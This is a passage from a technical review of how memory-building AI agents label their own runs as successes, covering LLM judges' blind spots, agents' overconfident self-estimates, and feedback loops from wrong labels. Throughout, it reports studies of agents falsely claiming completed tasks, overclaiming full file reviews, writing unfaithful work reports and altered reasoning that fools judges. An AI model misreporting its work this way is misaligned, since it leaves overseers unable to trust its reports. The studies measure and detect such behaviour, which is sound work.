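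LLM judges can still achieve high precision. In *CUA-Universe* (2026), which trains agents that use both a screen and a command line, three people re-scored 480 runs that the judge had accepted, without seeing its scores. They found 475 full successes, five partial ones and no failures. *MM-ToolSandBox* (2026) tested four judges on the same 100 runs of agents that work with images. The strictest accepted 2 of the 56 failed runs but also rejected 12 of the 44 good ones. Another judge accepted 10 of the failed runs.

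An operator can estimate its judge's precision by having people label a random sample of the runs the judge accepted. Estimating sensitivity also requires a labeled random sample of the runs it rejected.

### Catching faults the judge can't see

Testing a judge on runs with known faults can also give misleading results. Suppose a support agent refunds the right amount without checking whether the customer is eligible. Its reply is the same as that of an agent that did check, so a judge that reads only the request and the reply can't detect the missing step. The judge may still reject the run for another reason, and a carelessly designed test would count that rejection as detecting the fault.

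*trajectory-judge* (Mohammadi, 2026) presents a test that exposes this. In a simulated support desk, a scripted agent always follows the correct procedure, which is to identify the customer, look up the order, read the policy, check eligibility, issue the refund or pass the case on, and then reply. A program copies a correct run and introduces a single fault. The collection has 100 correct runs and 300 faulty ones, 50 for each of six kinds of fault. Four of the six kinds leave the final reply unchanged.

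A judge that saw only the request and the reply flagged between 34% and 76% of the faults of those four kinds. It ran on Qwen2.5-14B, a model with 14 billion parameters. But in each case its input was identical to that of the correct run, and it flagged the correct run just as often. Mohammadi therefore measures detection as a difference:

$$\Delta = \text{share of faulty runs flagged} - \text{share of their correct originals flagged}$$

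For these four kinds of fault, $\Delta$ was exactly zero. The apparent detection came from the judge's tendency to flag certain replies even when the run was correct. For example, it flagged the correct run in 13 of 17 full-price refunds, but never when the agent refused a refund because the return period had expired. Faults that can only occur during a refund therefore seemed easier to catch.

The same model did much better when it received every step with an instruction to check each one. It flagged all 200 faults that left the reply unchanged and none of the 100 correct runs. A smaller model, Llama 3.1 8B, flagged nearly everything when given the same steps and instruction. The table shows what each judge would have let into a memory bank.

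| Judge | Correct runs accepted (of 100) | Faulty runs accepted (of 300) |
|---|---|---|
| 14B model, request and reply only | 67 | 116 |
| 14B model, checking every step | 100 | 43 |
| 8B model, checking every step | 0 | 3 |

The 8B judge accepted only three runs, and all three were faulty. Its 99% detection rate, reported alone, would make it look like the best of the three judges. It named the right step in three-quarters of the faulty runs it flagged, but it also flagged every run without a fault. Mohammadi tested one prompt, and the two models come from different companies, so size may not explain the difference.

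Part of the 14B model's improvement came from the instruction. When it saw every step but had to judge only the reply, $\Delta$ on the four hidden kinds of fault fell from 1.00 to 0.69. It still caught every refund that was for the wrong amount or lacked the eligibility check. But it caught only 32 of 50 runs in which the agent looked up an invented product code, and 6 of 50 in which the agent fetched the order again instead of reading the policy.

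Checking the steps also didn't lead the judge to check the reply. Of the 43 faulty runs it accepted, 41 contained an invented promise. In one, the agent said it had cancelled a subscription that appeared nowhere in the record. The judge went through all six steps, concluded that the agent had followed the procedure, and accepted the run with a confidence of 0.92. It caught an invented promise about a voucher all 8 times, but caught the other three invented promises only once in 42 runs.

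The step-checking result probably doesn't carry over fully to real agents. Mohammadi also let the 14B model handle 60 cases itself. A rule checker found 13 faulty runs among them, but the same model, acting as judge, caught only 6. The 7 it missed all stopped early with a reply that sounded like a resolution. The judge raised no false alarms on 100 correct scripted runs, but that result is still compatible with a false alarm rate of up to 3.6%. At that rate, if only 5% of a company's runs were faulty, nearly half of the judge's alarms could be false.

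A judge's verdicts can also change when the software that runs its model is updated. After one such update, the judge that saw only replies flagged 20–26% of the hidden faults, down from 34–76%, even though its model and instructions were the same. Anyone who changes that software should therefore measure the judge's error rates again.

### Believing the agent's account

Judges often accept what an agent writes about its own work. In one run that Lù and colleagues describe, a user asked for the product in the second row and second column of a page. The agent opened the second product in the first row, but wrote that it had found the right one. The judge, which had no screenshot, repeated the claim and accepted the run. In another run, the agent tried several times to apply a search filter and failed, but wrote that it had succeeded. The judge also reported that the filter was in place.

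*Gaming the Judge* (2026) found that changing an agent's written reasoning while keeping its actions and screens the same made judges accept failed runs much more often. Warning the judges reduced the effect but did not eliminate it.

One option is to withhold the agent's reasoning from the judge, which reduces accuracy only slightly, if at all, on phone runs. In Wang and colleagues' tests with three screenshots per run, including the reasoning improved GPT-5-mini's accuracy by about 2 to 3 percentage points and made no difference to Qwen2.5-VL's. Accuracy may fall more when the judge has less other evidence. For example, ReasoningBank's judge would have only the actions and the final page without the reasoning.

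### Overlooked conditions and the last screen

LLM judges also make mistakes unrelated to the agent's wording. In Lù and colleagues' study, a user asked an agent to buy the cheapest cereal with a cartoon character on the box. The agent found it, put it in the shopping cart and stopped without buying it, but the judge wrote that the agent had "identified and purchased" the cereal. The most common errors among the Qwen-based phone judges were accepting half-finished tasks and missing a condition, such as "nearest" in a request for the nearest car park.

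The phone judges also accepted runs because the final screen looked like that of a successful run, without checking the actual answer. Both GPT-5-mini and Qwen2.5-VL did this.

More often, relying too much on the last screen led judges to reject runs where the agent had finished the task and then moved on to another screen. This was the leading cause of error for the GPT-based judges.

### Long runs, wrong inputs and side effects

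*BabelJudge* (KC, 2026) proposes tests for two more weaknesses. A judge may prefer a longer run even if the extra steps achieve nothing, or it may fail to notice that an agent gave a tool the wrong input, such as the wrong city for a weather forecast. KC hasn't published results for agent runs, so the missed product codes in Mohammadi's test are better evidence that judges miss wrong inputs, though they come from a single model.

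The evidence that LLM judges prefer longer answers comes from tests on written answers. A small judge that KC tested chose a padded answer over the original in 7.5% of English comparisons and 25% of Hindi ones. In Subramanian's tests, judges were 11 to 33 points less accurate when the more elaborate answer was the worse one than when it was the better one. These judges were choosing between two answers, but a success label is a verdict on a single run, so it isn't clear that the preference carries over.

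Judges are bad at noticing side effects. When Lù and colleagues' GPT-4o mini judge reported one, it was right only about 7% of the time. In the re-test, the generative judges had F1 scores of 27–34% on side effects, compared with 84–90% on detecting agents going in circles. Kev-4B never reported a side effect. Only 19 of the 292 runs had one, so these figures are rough. Still, a run in which the agent ordered the right kettle and also an unwanted toaster could well be labelled a success.

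The phone study found no sign that judges are more lenient with agents built on their own family of models. GPT-5-mini was about equally lenient with GPT-based and other agents, and Qwen2.5-VL was stricter with failed runs by agents from its own family.

### Narrower questions and a look at the environment

An LLM judge can be more reliable when asked about one specific thing. *SWE-MISBEHAVIOR* (2026) compared LLM judges with human labels on 200 coding agent runs. The judges agreed strongly with the human labels on narrow questions, such as whether the agent had damaged its working environment. They struggled to decide whether the agent had followed all its instructions, because that requires tracking every action in a long log.

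*Catching One in Five* (2026), a study of agents that handle real transactions, similarly separates faults visible within one turn of a conversation from faults that depend on earlier turns, and uses this distinction to explain which ones judges miss. An operator might therefore ask a judge separately about each condition in the request, or about false completion claims, which the next section covers.

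A judge can also inspect the result of a run. Shi and colleagues replayed the agent's actions to restore the final state of each file, database and office task, then gave the judge tools to examine it. For search tasks, the judge could search the web itself. Access to these tools raised GPT-5-mini's average F1 score from 59% to 72% and DeepSeek-V3.2's from 64% to 77%. With tools, DeepSeek-V3.2 did slightly better than the best model that only read the runs.

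The gains were uneven, with GPT-5-mini improving by 31 points on presentation tasks but only 2 on database tasks. Allowing the judge more steps helped, but giving it both screenshots and accessibility trees sometimes hurt its performance, as in the web study.

An inspection also requires an environment that still exists or can be rebuilt. A page on a live website may have changed by the time the judge looks, and replaying the agent's actions could place a second order.

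## Agents grading their own work

The cheapest success signal is the agent's own verdict, because it needs no tests, reference answer or separate judge. A memory system can get that verdict in three ways:

- **A completion claim** is part of the run itself. The agent finishes with a message such as "your refund has been processed", or writes "success" in a status field.
- **A second call** gives the finished run back to the same model and asks for a verdict. In Philip and colleagues' version of ReasoningBank, the question is "Did the agent successfully complete the task?" The model replies with "success" or "failure" and a short reason.
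- **A stated probability** is the model's estimate of how likely the run is to have succeeded, such as 73%. The operator decides how high the estimate must be for the run to enter memory.

Philip and colleagues' version adds the reason from the second call to the prompt that extracts lessons. If the model wrongly judges a failed run successful, that prompt also contains an explanation of why the run supposedly worked.

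For tasks that change a web page, the longer original prompt from Ouyang and colleagues includes the instruction "No need to consider the bot's response", so the judge should base its verdict on the actions and the final page, not the agent's closing claim. But the judge still reads the agent's reasoning from earlier steps, which can contain the same mistaken belief.

### Predicted and actual success on 100 coding tasks

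Kaddour, Patel and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic Uncertainty Reveals Agentic Overconfidence*, tested agents' estimates of the probability of success on 100 random tasks from SWE-Bench Pro. Three models attempted the tasks. For each attempt, a separate agent running on the same model read the issue and the patch, explored the changed code and estimated the probability that the patch was correct. Other agents gave estimates before the work began, or after being told to look for bugs.

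The second and last columns of predictions are calculated from the published gaps between predicted and actual success.

| Model | Tasks solved | Predicted after reading the patch | Predicted before starting | Predicted after looking for bugs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 Codex | 35% | 73% | 70% | 61% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 22% | 77% | 99% | 62% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 27% | 61% | 64% | 47% |

If a memory bank stored every patch that the ordinary reviewer rated at least 70% likely to be correct, it would accept 72% of the failed patches. This share is the signal's leniency.

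Some of the gap may come from the benchmark. Patches counted as correct only if they passed hidden tests, and by OpenAI's earlier estimate, about 30% of SWE-Bench Pro's tasks are broken. If a correct patch had failed the tests on every broken task, the true success rates would be 30 points higher. GPT-5.2 Codex and Opus 4.5 would then be overconfident by only 8 and 4 points, but Gemini 3 Pro would still be overconfident by 25. The real effect is probably much smaller, since agents also write wrong patches for broken tasks, and some wrong patches pass the tests.

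For a memory bank, a bigger problem than overconfidence is that the estimates barely separated good patches from bad ones. After the reviewer had read the patch, the AUROC was 0.58 for GPT-5.2 Codex, 0.55 for Opus 4.5 and 0.51 for Gemini 3 Pro, where 0.5 is chance. If a model's estimates were always 40 points too high, an operator could subtract 40, but that would not make it easier to tell good patches from bad ones.

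### Why reading the finished patch didn't help

In this study, all three models judged success slightly less accurately after seeing the patch than before any work began, even though the patch gave them more information. The estimates made beforehand had AUROCs of 0.62 for GPT-5.2 Codex, 0.64 for Opus 4.5 and 0.53 for Gemini 3 Pro. With only 100 tasks, differences this small could be chance, so the safe conclusion is that seeing the patch brought no clear benefit.

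Kaddour and colleagues suggest that a plausible patch draws the reviewer's attention away from what makes the task difficult. One task asked for a new dark-mode setting in the web browser qutebrowser. Before the work began, the model estimated a 45% chance of success. The main risk it listed was that the patch needed the exact name of an option in Chromium, the software underneath the browser. The reviewer that read the patch commented that its logic seemed sound and estimated an 82% chance of success, but the patch failed.

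Estimates made during the work were also misleading. Opus 4.5 estimated its chance of success at 58% a quarter of the way through, 37% at the halfway point and 17% after three quarters, but 61% once the patch was finished. Its confidence fell by 46 points in runs that went on to succeed and by 38 points in runs that failed, so falling confidence did not predict failure. The estimates may have reflected how complete the patch looked. Gemini 3 Pro was a partial exception, as its AUROC rose from 0.49 to 0.64 by the halfway point.

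### What changed when the reviewer looked for bugs

Kaddour and colleagues also tried an adversarial review, in which they prompted the reviewer to search for flaws before giving an estimate. This sometimes worked very well. In a task from the library catalogue OpenLibrary, a patch added a missing identifier to the list of fields that the program fetches. The ordinary reviewer judged this sensible and gave the patch an 85% chance of success. The adversarial reviewer followed the data further and found that a later function would leave the identifier out of the output. It estimated a 25% chance, and the patch failed.

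Across all three models, the share of failed patches rated at 70% or higher dropped from 72% to 45%. The reviewer may have found real faults, which should lower its estimates mainly for bad patches, or it may have lowered its estimates for good and bad patches alike.

| Model | Estimate lowered on good patches | Estimate lowered on bad patches | AUROC, ordinary review | AUROC, adversarial review |
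|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 Codex | 11 points | 12 points | 0.58 | 0.55 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 5 points | 18 points | 0.51 | 0.57 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 8 points | 16 points | 0.55 | 0.64 |

For GPT-5.2 Codex, the adversarial prompt lowered every estimate by about the same amount. An operator could get much the same result without the adversarial prompt by raising the threshold by 12 points. Rescaling the ordinary estimates with a simple formula brought them closer to the true success rates than the adversarial prompt did.

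For Gemini 3 Pro and Opus 4.5, the estimates fell more on bad patches than on good ones, so the search for bugs seems to have added information. But neither difference was statistically significant on its own. An adversarial review also cost more, at $0.52 per patch compared with $0.23.

Agreement between models was also a poor safeguard. Before the work began, all three models predicted the same outcome on 87% of the tasks, but only 13% of those predictions were right. In the adversarial reviews, they agreed on 44% of the tasks and were right on 38% of those.

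### Why self-preference doesn't explain the overconfidence

Language models sometimes favour their own text, so a reviewer might overrate a patch because the same model wrote it. Kaddour and colleagues tested for this by swapping patches between GPT-5.2 Codex and Gemini 3 Pro on 25 tasks.

GPT-5.2 Codex and Gemini 3 Pro both rated GPT's patches higher than Gemini's. GPT-5.2 Codex gave its own patches an average of 74% and Gemini's 51%, while Gemini 3 Pro gave its own 72% and GPT's 91%. GPT's patches did succeed more often on the full set of tasks, so part of GPT-5.2 Codex's apparent self-preference may be a correct judgement of quality.

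The reviewers were overconfident in every combination, including when they judged another model's work. Operators therefore can't assume that replacing self-review with review by a different model will fix the overconfidence.

### When the agent says it's done and the database says otherwise

An agent's claim that it completed a task is easier to check than a probability if a program can inspect the result. *From Confident Closing to Silent Failure* (Advani, 2026) compared agents' claims with the final state of the environment in two benchmarks. It calls a run a "false success" if the agent says it completed the task but the environment shows that it didn't.

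The larger collection has 9,876 customer-service runs from τ²-bench by eight models, including GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Pro. The benchmark's reward marked 1,730 of them as failures. A program searched the agent's closing message in each failed run for set phrases. It counted wording such as "successfully" or "has been" as a claim of success, and wording such as "I cannot" or a transfer to a human as an honest failure. It treated messages with both kinds or neither as ambiguous.

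The last column of the table estimates the share of wrong runs in a memory bank that stored every run with a success claim. The estimates assume that all the successful runs ended with such a claim. If some didn't, the shares would be higher.

| Domain | Failed runs | False claim of success | Honest failure | Ambiguous | Wrong runs among stored successes |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Airline | 393 | 45% | 38% | 17% | 11% |
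| Retail | 895 | 47% | 28% | 24% | 12% |
| Telecom | 442 | 3% | 79% | 18% | 0.4% |

In the airline and retail tasks, only the agent can change the database, and the customer has to rely on the agent's account of what happened. In the telecom tasks, the simulated customer can check whether the phone works, so an agent that wrongly claims to have fixed it will probably be told there is still no signal. Advani treats this as a hypothesis, because telecom is the only domain of this kind and it also differs from the others in other ways. Still, it suggests completion claims are more trustworthy when someone else can check the result before the run ends.

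GPT-5.2 falsely claimed success in 13% of its failures, compared with 79% for Qwen3-Max-Thinking, a model that writes long reasoning before it answers. Advani found that in this reasoning, the model tended to argue that the requested action should have worked, without checking whether it had.

### Agents that always report success

In AppWorld, the benchmark of simulated everyday apps, agents write "success" or "fail" in a status field, so Advani could tell what they claimed without interpreting a closing message. Among 1,879 failed runs with an entry in this field, the agent had written "success" in 1,425, or 75.8%.

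Advani had to leave out two of the four agent designs because they never wrote "fail". They reported success all 2,602 times they finished. A success label from such an agent shows only that the run finished. Anyone using a status field as a success signal should first check that the agent sometimes reports failure.

Even with the other two designs, the field would have been a poor filter for a memory bank. Agents with those designs wrote "success" in 2,014 runs, and about 71% of those runs were failures. The models were GPT-4o, GPT-4 Turbo, LLaMA 3 and DeepSeekCoder, all out of date by 2026, so the 75.8% figure is weak evidence about current agents.

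### Judges and word counts

Advani then tested whether LLM judges could tell false successes from real ones on τ²-bench, using five judges and five prompts, including one that asked the judge to go through the run turn by turn. The highest AUROC was 0.64, from Claude Sonnet 4.5 with the agent's closing message removed. Giving some of the judges the benchmark's own list of expected actions didn't help.

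The agent's closing message seems to have caused much of the trouble. Advani compared failed runs where the agent admitted failure with ones where the agent claimed success, and the judges rated the ones where the agent claimed success as more complete.

These AUROCs are much lower than the 0.87–0.93 that judges reached on the web runs described earlier. Advani's judges were older, and the test left out failures that the agents had admitted, which are probably the easiest to recognise.

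A simple text classifier did better. It counts the words and word pairs in a run and learns from labelled examples which ones tend to accompany false claims. On tasks that weren't in its training data, two versions had AUROCs of 0.83 and 0.85. It takes about a millisecond per run, compared with about four seconds for a judge.

Advani reports that checking the most suspicious 10% of runs would catch 72% of false successes with the classifier and 13% with the best judge. This comparison exaggerates the difference because false successes were much more common in the judge's test. The published precision figures imply that they made up about 45% of runs there and about 7% in the classifier's test. At 45%, checking a tenth of the runs can catch at most about 22% of the false successes. AUROC is a fairer comparison because it doesn't depend on how common false successes are. It was 0.83 for the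 classifier and 0.64 for the judge.

The AppWorld results, 0.95 for the classifier and 0.54 for the best judge, are limited evidence about filtering because the test compared failed runs with false claims to failed runs with honest ones. A perfect judge would mark every run as failed and have no reason to score the two groups differently. The classifier learned to predict what the agent wrote in the status field, which an operator can read directly.

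### How far to trust the labels

The phrase search on τ²-bench is crude. It counts any message containing "has been" as a claim of success unless the message also admits failure, so "your complaint has been noted" would count. But when Advani had people check 100 of the supposed false successes, they confirmed 92.

Errors in the benchmark are harder to rule out. If an answer key is wrong, an agent that made the right change and truthfully reported it counts as a false success. The airline tasks in particular have had many such errors.

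The classifier may only have learned to spot the phrases used to make the labels. Hiding the 30 most important words and phrases made almost no difference, and it worked nearly as well without the closing message. But in both checks, the training and test data could include runs of the same tasks, which makes classification easier. Its AUROC fell to between 0.67 and 0.70 when it was trained on airline runs and tested on retail runs, or the reverse. With 100 labelled examples of each kind from the new domain, one version's AUROC recovered to 0.83. An operator would therefore need some checked runs from its own tasks before relying on such a classifier.

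### False claims by newer agents

Newer models still falsely claim to have completed tasks, though some do so far less often than others. In *CodeActionBench* (Lyu, Jiang and colleagues, 2026), agents write programs to control simulated robot arms. Each agent made three attempts at 25 tasks. It ended each attempt by stating whether it had succeeded, and a hidden program checked whether the objects were in the right place.

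The agents reported 88–98% of their real successes as successes. The last column of the table is calculated from that range.

| Agent | Successful attempts | Failed attempts | Failures reported as successes | Share of success claims that were false |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra (Codex CLI) | 55 | 20 | 3 (15%) | 5–6% |
| Claude Opus 5 (benchmark's own software) | 37 | 38 | 13 (34%) | 26–29% |
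| Claude Opus 5 (Claude Code) | 34 | 41 | 11 (27%) | 25–27% |

GPT-6 Astra's claims were more trustworthy partly because it was less likely to report a failure as a success, and partly because it had fewer failures. The counts are small, so the 15% could easily be off by ten percentage points or more.

Long, tedious tasks produce much higher rates. *Quantifying Overclaiming Propensity in Frontier LLM Agents* (Smyth, Mantilla-Ramos et al., 2026) tested 12 models by asking them to review sets of files, such as the code of a billing service, and comparing each report with what the agent had read. A file counted as read if the agent had read even one line of it, yet agents missed at least one file in 67.9% of 1,140 runs. In 80.4% of those runs, the agent either claimed full coverage or didn't mention the gap in its report.

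A memory system that stored every review that admitted no gaps would have kept 988 runs, 63% of them incomplete. Agents that falsely claimed a full review missed 58% of the faults the researchers had planted, compared with 32% for agents that opened every file. Smyth and colleagues made the file sets large and complicated because simpler ones didn't reliably produce false claims, so these rates apply to demanding reviews.

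They suspect that training rewards reports that look complete. OpenAI gave a similar explanation for o3's false claims about its own actions, and responded by training on impossible tasks and rewarding honest admissions of failure. The GPT-5.6 models came out after that change, but their reports were still misleading in 93.6% of the reviews they left incomplete.

*EmbodiedMonitor* (Yang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) tests whether agents notice that something has gone wrong. Eight models, including GPT-6.1 Sol, Claude Sonnet 5.5 and Gemini 3.8 Flash, each carried out 100 tasks in simulated homes. In about half the runs, the simulator interfered at least once, for example by making the agent drop an object. The agent got no error message and had to notice the change from its view of the room and a text description of what it could see.

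Late in the runs, the models overestimated their current progress by 11 to 22 percentage points. After the runs, they still generally overestimated how much of the task they had completed, although their judgments were more accurate than their initial forecasts. One agent had to eat a piece of bread but dropped it on the floor, where it remained in view. The agent saw that its hand was empty, concluded that it had probably eaten the bread and reported progress with 88% confidence.

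These studies found that models released in the second half of 2026 were still overconfident. None of them repeated Kaddour and colleagues' experiment with newer models, so they can't show whether overconfidence has shrunk.

### When self-evaluation is useful

An agent's report of failure deserves more trust than its report of success. In Advani's AppWorld data, agents wrote "fail" in 454 runs, and the published totals imply that all of those runs had failed. A memory system can therefore use self-evaluation to exclude runs from its stored successes, and look for other evidence before labeling any run a success.

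Stated confidence can also help an operator decide which runs to check first. In *EmbodiedMonitor*, the confidence that models stated after a run separated their correct verdicts from their wrong ones with an AUROC between 0.69 and 0.86. The coding study instead measured how well the estimates separated good patches from bad ones.

The raw confidence percentages were still too high, but an operator can adjust them with a formula fitted to runs whose outcomes are known. For the verdicts after the run, this cut the average gap between stated confidence and actual accuracy from 9–35 points to 9–14 points. The adjustment doesn't make a model better at recognising its mistakes, though. When Gemini 3.8 Flash judged whether its last action had changed anything, its adjusted confidence matched its accuracy almost perfectly, but only because nearly every judgement got about the same score, which made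 the scores useless for choosing between runs.

Asking a narrower question also works better than asking whether the task succeeded. *Characterizing and Detecting Unfaithful Work Reports by Coding Agents* (Yang, He and colleagues, 2026) examined 435 reports from real sessions between developers and coding agents. Of these, 37% contained at least one claim that was false or went beyond the evidence. In one session, an agent said that its change ensured a database's tables would exist. But the code it relied on skipped every instruction to create a table, because each began with a comment. The agent discovered this only after the user ran into the same errors.

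The researchers gave GPT-6 Astra the report and the record of the work, and asked whether the report contained any unfaithful claims. This simple check had an F1 score of about 80%, averaged over faithful and unfaithful reports. A detector that checks each claim against the record, guided by a list of common kinds of misreporting, reached 93%. The model was checking another agent's work, but an agent could check its own report the same way.

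A report can pass this check even if the task failed, because an agent can truthfully say that all the tests passed when the tests were too weak to catch its mistake.

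## What a wrong success label does once it is stored

A wrong success label affects later work only if an agent retrieves the entry and acts on it. Asadolahi, Amini and colleagues (2026), in *Memory Reward Inflation in Self-Improving LLM Agents*, therefore treat an entry's influence as a product of two factors:

$$\text{influence} = \text{probability of retrieval} \times \text{trust once retrieved}$$

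A false label can raise either factor.

### Retrieved more often, or trusted more

A wrong label can affect retrieval in memory systems that rank entries by their stored score. Suppose a bank holds 50 good runs scored 1 and 50 failed runs correctly scored 0, and the chance of retrieving an entry is proportional to $e^{Q/T}$, where $Q$ is the stored score and $T$ sets how strongly retrieval favours high scores. With $T = 0.5$, a good run is about 7.4 times as likely to be retrieved as a failed one, so failed runs make up 12% of retrievals. If the grader had wrongly scored all the failed runs 1, they would make up 50%.

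In general, raising the score of $W$ failed runs from 0 to $b$, in a bank with $R$ good runs scored 1, multiplies the failed runs' share of retrievals by:

$$A = \frac{e^{b/T}\,(W + Re^{1/T})}{We^{b/T} + Re^{1/T}}$$

In the example, $A$ is about 4.2. It is larger when errors are rare. With 5 failed runs and 95 good ones, $A$ is about 7, but the failed runs' share of retrievals only rises from under 1% to 5%.

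A wrong label can also do harm through the agent's trust in it, even if the system doesn't use labels to rank entries. A system may retrieve entries only because their tasks resemble the new one, but show the agent each entry's stored label. The agent then treats a failed run marked as a success as an example to follow. Wrong entries are retrieved no more often than before, but each one has a larger effect. If the system also ranks entries by label, wrong entries are retrieved more often as well, and the two effects multiply.

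In systems that store only accepted runs, such as Agent Workflow Memory, a false success label also creates an entry that would otherwise not exist.

### How often models approve their own wrong answers

Asadolahi and colleagues tested how many wrong entries self-grading lets in by having three models answer factual questions and grade their own answers without seeing the correct ones. Claude Haiku 4.5 approved 31% of its wrong answers, GPT-5.4-mini 54% and GPT-5.4 41%. These figures can't be used to rank the models, because the researchers did not establish the correct answers in the same way for all three.

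The rates can also vary for a single model. In a bank of 300 Haiku answers used for further tests, 144 were labeled successes, but only 15 of those were correct. Haiku must therefore have approved at least 45% of its wrong answers there, well above the headline 31%. Because the questions were also very hard for Haiku, about nine in ten of the answers labeled successes were wrong.

### A loop model with measured values

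Wrong entries may lead to more errors, and some of those errors will also get success labels. Asadolahi and colleagues built a simple mathematical model of this loop and measured its parameters on BIRD, a benchmark in which an agent turns questions into SQL database queries.

The agent, modelled on Memento, worked through 1,534 questions. For each one, it retrieved the four most similar earlier attempts with their labels, then wrote a plan and a query. The same language model graded the attempt without seeing the correct result, and the agent stored the attempt with that grade as its label. Retrieval ignored the labels, so a wrong one could affect later attempts only if the model trusted it.

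The loop model has four parameters. "Trusted" here means that an entry has a success label.

- **Base error, $e_0 = 0.32$:** the agent's error rate when none of the retrieved entries is both trusted and wrong.
- **Leniency, $l = 0.76$:** the probability that the grader accepts a wrong query.
- **Sensitivity, $s = 0.90$:** the probability that it accepts a correct query.
- **Coupling, $\kappa = 0.38$:** the increase in the error rate as the share of wrong trusted entries goes from zero to one.

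If $p$ is the share of trusted entries that are wrong, the agent's error rate is:

$$e(p) = e_0 + \kappa p$$

The grader then accepts some of the wrong queries and most of the correct ones. The wrong share of the newly trusted entries is:

$$p_{\text{new}} = \frac{e(p)\,l}{e(p)\,l + (1-e(p))\,s}$$

This is the earlier precision formula, rewritten to give the share of accepted runs that are wrong, with an error rate that now depends on the memory. The table applies it from a clean start, assuming for simplicity that each round's new entries replace the old ones.

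| Round | Wrong share of trusted entries at the start | Agent's error rate | Wrong share of newly trusted entries |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0% | 32% | 28% |
| 2 | 28% | 43% | 39% |
| 3 | 39% | 47% | 43% |
| 4 | 43% | 48% | 44% |
| Limit | 45% | 49% | 45% |

The process settles where the new entries are wrong as often as the old ones. Setting $p_{\text{new}} = p$ gives:

$$\kappa(l-s)p^2 + \big(e_0(l-s) + s - \kappa l\big)p - e_0 l = 0$$

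With the BIRD values, this becomes:

$$-0.0532p^2 + 0.5664p - 0.2432 = 0$$

The solution between 0 and 1 is $p \approx 0.448$, so the predicted error rate among trusted entries is 45% with feedback, compared with 28% without it. The actual rate in the agent's memory was 42%.

The errors level off at these values. With a coupling of 0.68 or higher and the other three values unchanged, an agent relying entirely on wrong entries would fail every task, so every trusted entry would eventually be wrong.

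For simplicity, the loop model assumes that all wrong entries are equally harmful and equally likely to be retrieved, and that the grader's error rates stay fixed. The real memory kept all its old entries, so it would change more slowly than the table suggests. A straight line is also only a rough fit for the coupling. It predicts a 70% error rate when all four retrieved entries are trusted and wrong, but the measured rate was 61%.

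### Hard questions could produce the same pattern

The match between 45% and 42% is weaker evidence for feedback than it looks. The agent got 46% of the questions wrong. With that error rate and the same leniency and sensitivity, the one-round formula gives 42% wrong entries without any feedback.

An otherwise identical agent with no memory got 47.6% of the questions wrong. If the same grader had labelled that agent's queries, with the same error rates, about 43% of the trusted entries would have been wrong. The loop is needed to explain the 46% error rate only if the base error is taken to be 32%.

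The 32% comes from questions for which the agent retrieved no wrong trusted entries, and those questions may have been easier. An agent that has written several correct queries for a database will probably get the next question about it right, whatever its memory contains.

Asadolahi and colleagues checked whether shared difficulty explained the coupling by splitting the questions into the benchmark's three difficulty levels, and found a coupling of 0.32 to 0.40 within each. But questions at the same level can still differ a lot in difficulty. They also recalculated the coupling as if the agent had retrieved eight entries per question, without rerunning the agent, and the coupling rose to 0.44. The agent never saw four of those eight entries, so those four can't have misled it. Shared difficulty therefore probably explains some of the coupling.

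The loop is plausible, but the rise from 28% to 45% probably overstates the effect of feedback on BIRD. An experiment that corrected some of the stored labels (described in the next section) gives better evidence that wrong labels cause errors.

### A map shortcut that earned the reward

A shortcut can also spread through memory when the benchmark supplies the label. Ye and colleagues ran ReasoningBank on WebArena using the benchmark's scores instead of an LLM judge's verdicts. One task asked whether Duquesne University in Pittsburgh is within an hour's drive of the city's airport.

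The website's directions page didn't work properly, so the agent took the coordinates of both places from the page's URL and used the haversine formula to calculate a straight-line distance of 21.7 kilometres. It multiplied this by 1.3 to allow for bends in the road, assumed a range of speeds and estimated a drive of 20 to 40 minutes. The run got full marks because the benchmark required only that the answer contain "yes".

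The answer was right, and the agent said it couldn't get directions from the site. But the calculation worked because an hour left plenty of room for error, and it would be much less reliable for a task that requires the exact driving time. The stored lesson left out this limitation and recommended the calculation as a "robust routing fallback".

Later tasks retrieved the lesson and used the formula again. The lesson entered memory in only some runs, and the earlier it did, the more often the agent retrieved and used it. Ye and colleagues suggest that this may help explain why results with memory varied so much. On the map tasks, the gap between the best and worst of three runs was 2.8 percentage points without memory and 8.3 points with ReasoningBank. Average success fell from 53.2% without memory to 48.6% with it, but the experiment can't show how much of that drop came from the formula.

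A wrong failure label can also produce a misleading lesson. In another task, an agent had to find how much a customer had spent at a shop on a particular day. The agent found no orders and correctly answered "$0.00", but the grader's expected answer was "0", so it marked the run as a failure. Because of that label, the memory system stored advice to look for purchases made under other accounts or through guest checkout.

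### Agents copy the runs they retrieve

The map lesson spread because agents tend to follow what they retrieve. Xiong and colleagues measured the harm from copying errors by running two versions of their driving agent. One was given its stored runs unchanged, and the other was given the same runs with the correct driving paths filled in.

The version with uncorrected examples did worse from the start. The gap widened over time when the memory stored every run, or every run that an LLM approved. When the memory stored only runs that came close enough to the known answer, the gap gradually closed, and after about 2,000 runs the agent that learned from its own accepted runs overtook the one with corrected examples.

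The researchers also added errors to the driving agent's starting memory and stored nothing new. Its performance still dropped sharply within 500 runs. Bad examples can therefore do harm without a feedback loop, because the agent keeps retrieving them.

### Using later results to judge a stored run

A memory system can also judge a stored run by how well agents do on later tasks after retrieving it. If they keep failing, the original success label may be wrong. Xiong and colleagues tested a rule that deletes a run once agents have retrieved it a minimum number of times and their average result on those later tasks is poor.

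The rule still needs a grader for the later tasks. The table shows how the agents did when the same grader chose which runs to store and graded the later tasks. The third agent identifies types of attack on a computer network.

| Agent | Grader | Success without deletion | Success with deletion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Health records | Known answers | 38.9% | 42.7% |
| Driving | Known answers | 50.9% | 51.8% |
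| Network attacks | Known answers | 63.3% | 67.7% |
| Health records | LLM | 31.4% | 32.0% |
| Driving | LLM | 37.0% | 34.0% |
| Network attacks | LLM | 60.7% | 53.1% |

Deleting stored examples helped all three agents when later tasks were graded against known answers, but hurt two of them when an LLM did the grading. Xiong and colleagues explain that the LLM sometimes misjudged those tasks, so the system deleted useful examples.

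The opposite mistake is also likely. A grader that accepts a shortcut once will probably accept later runs that copy it, and each copy will improve the original run's record. Later results are most useful as a check when they come from a source other than the original grader.

### Deleted rules can come back

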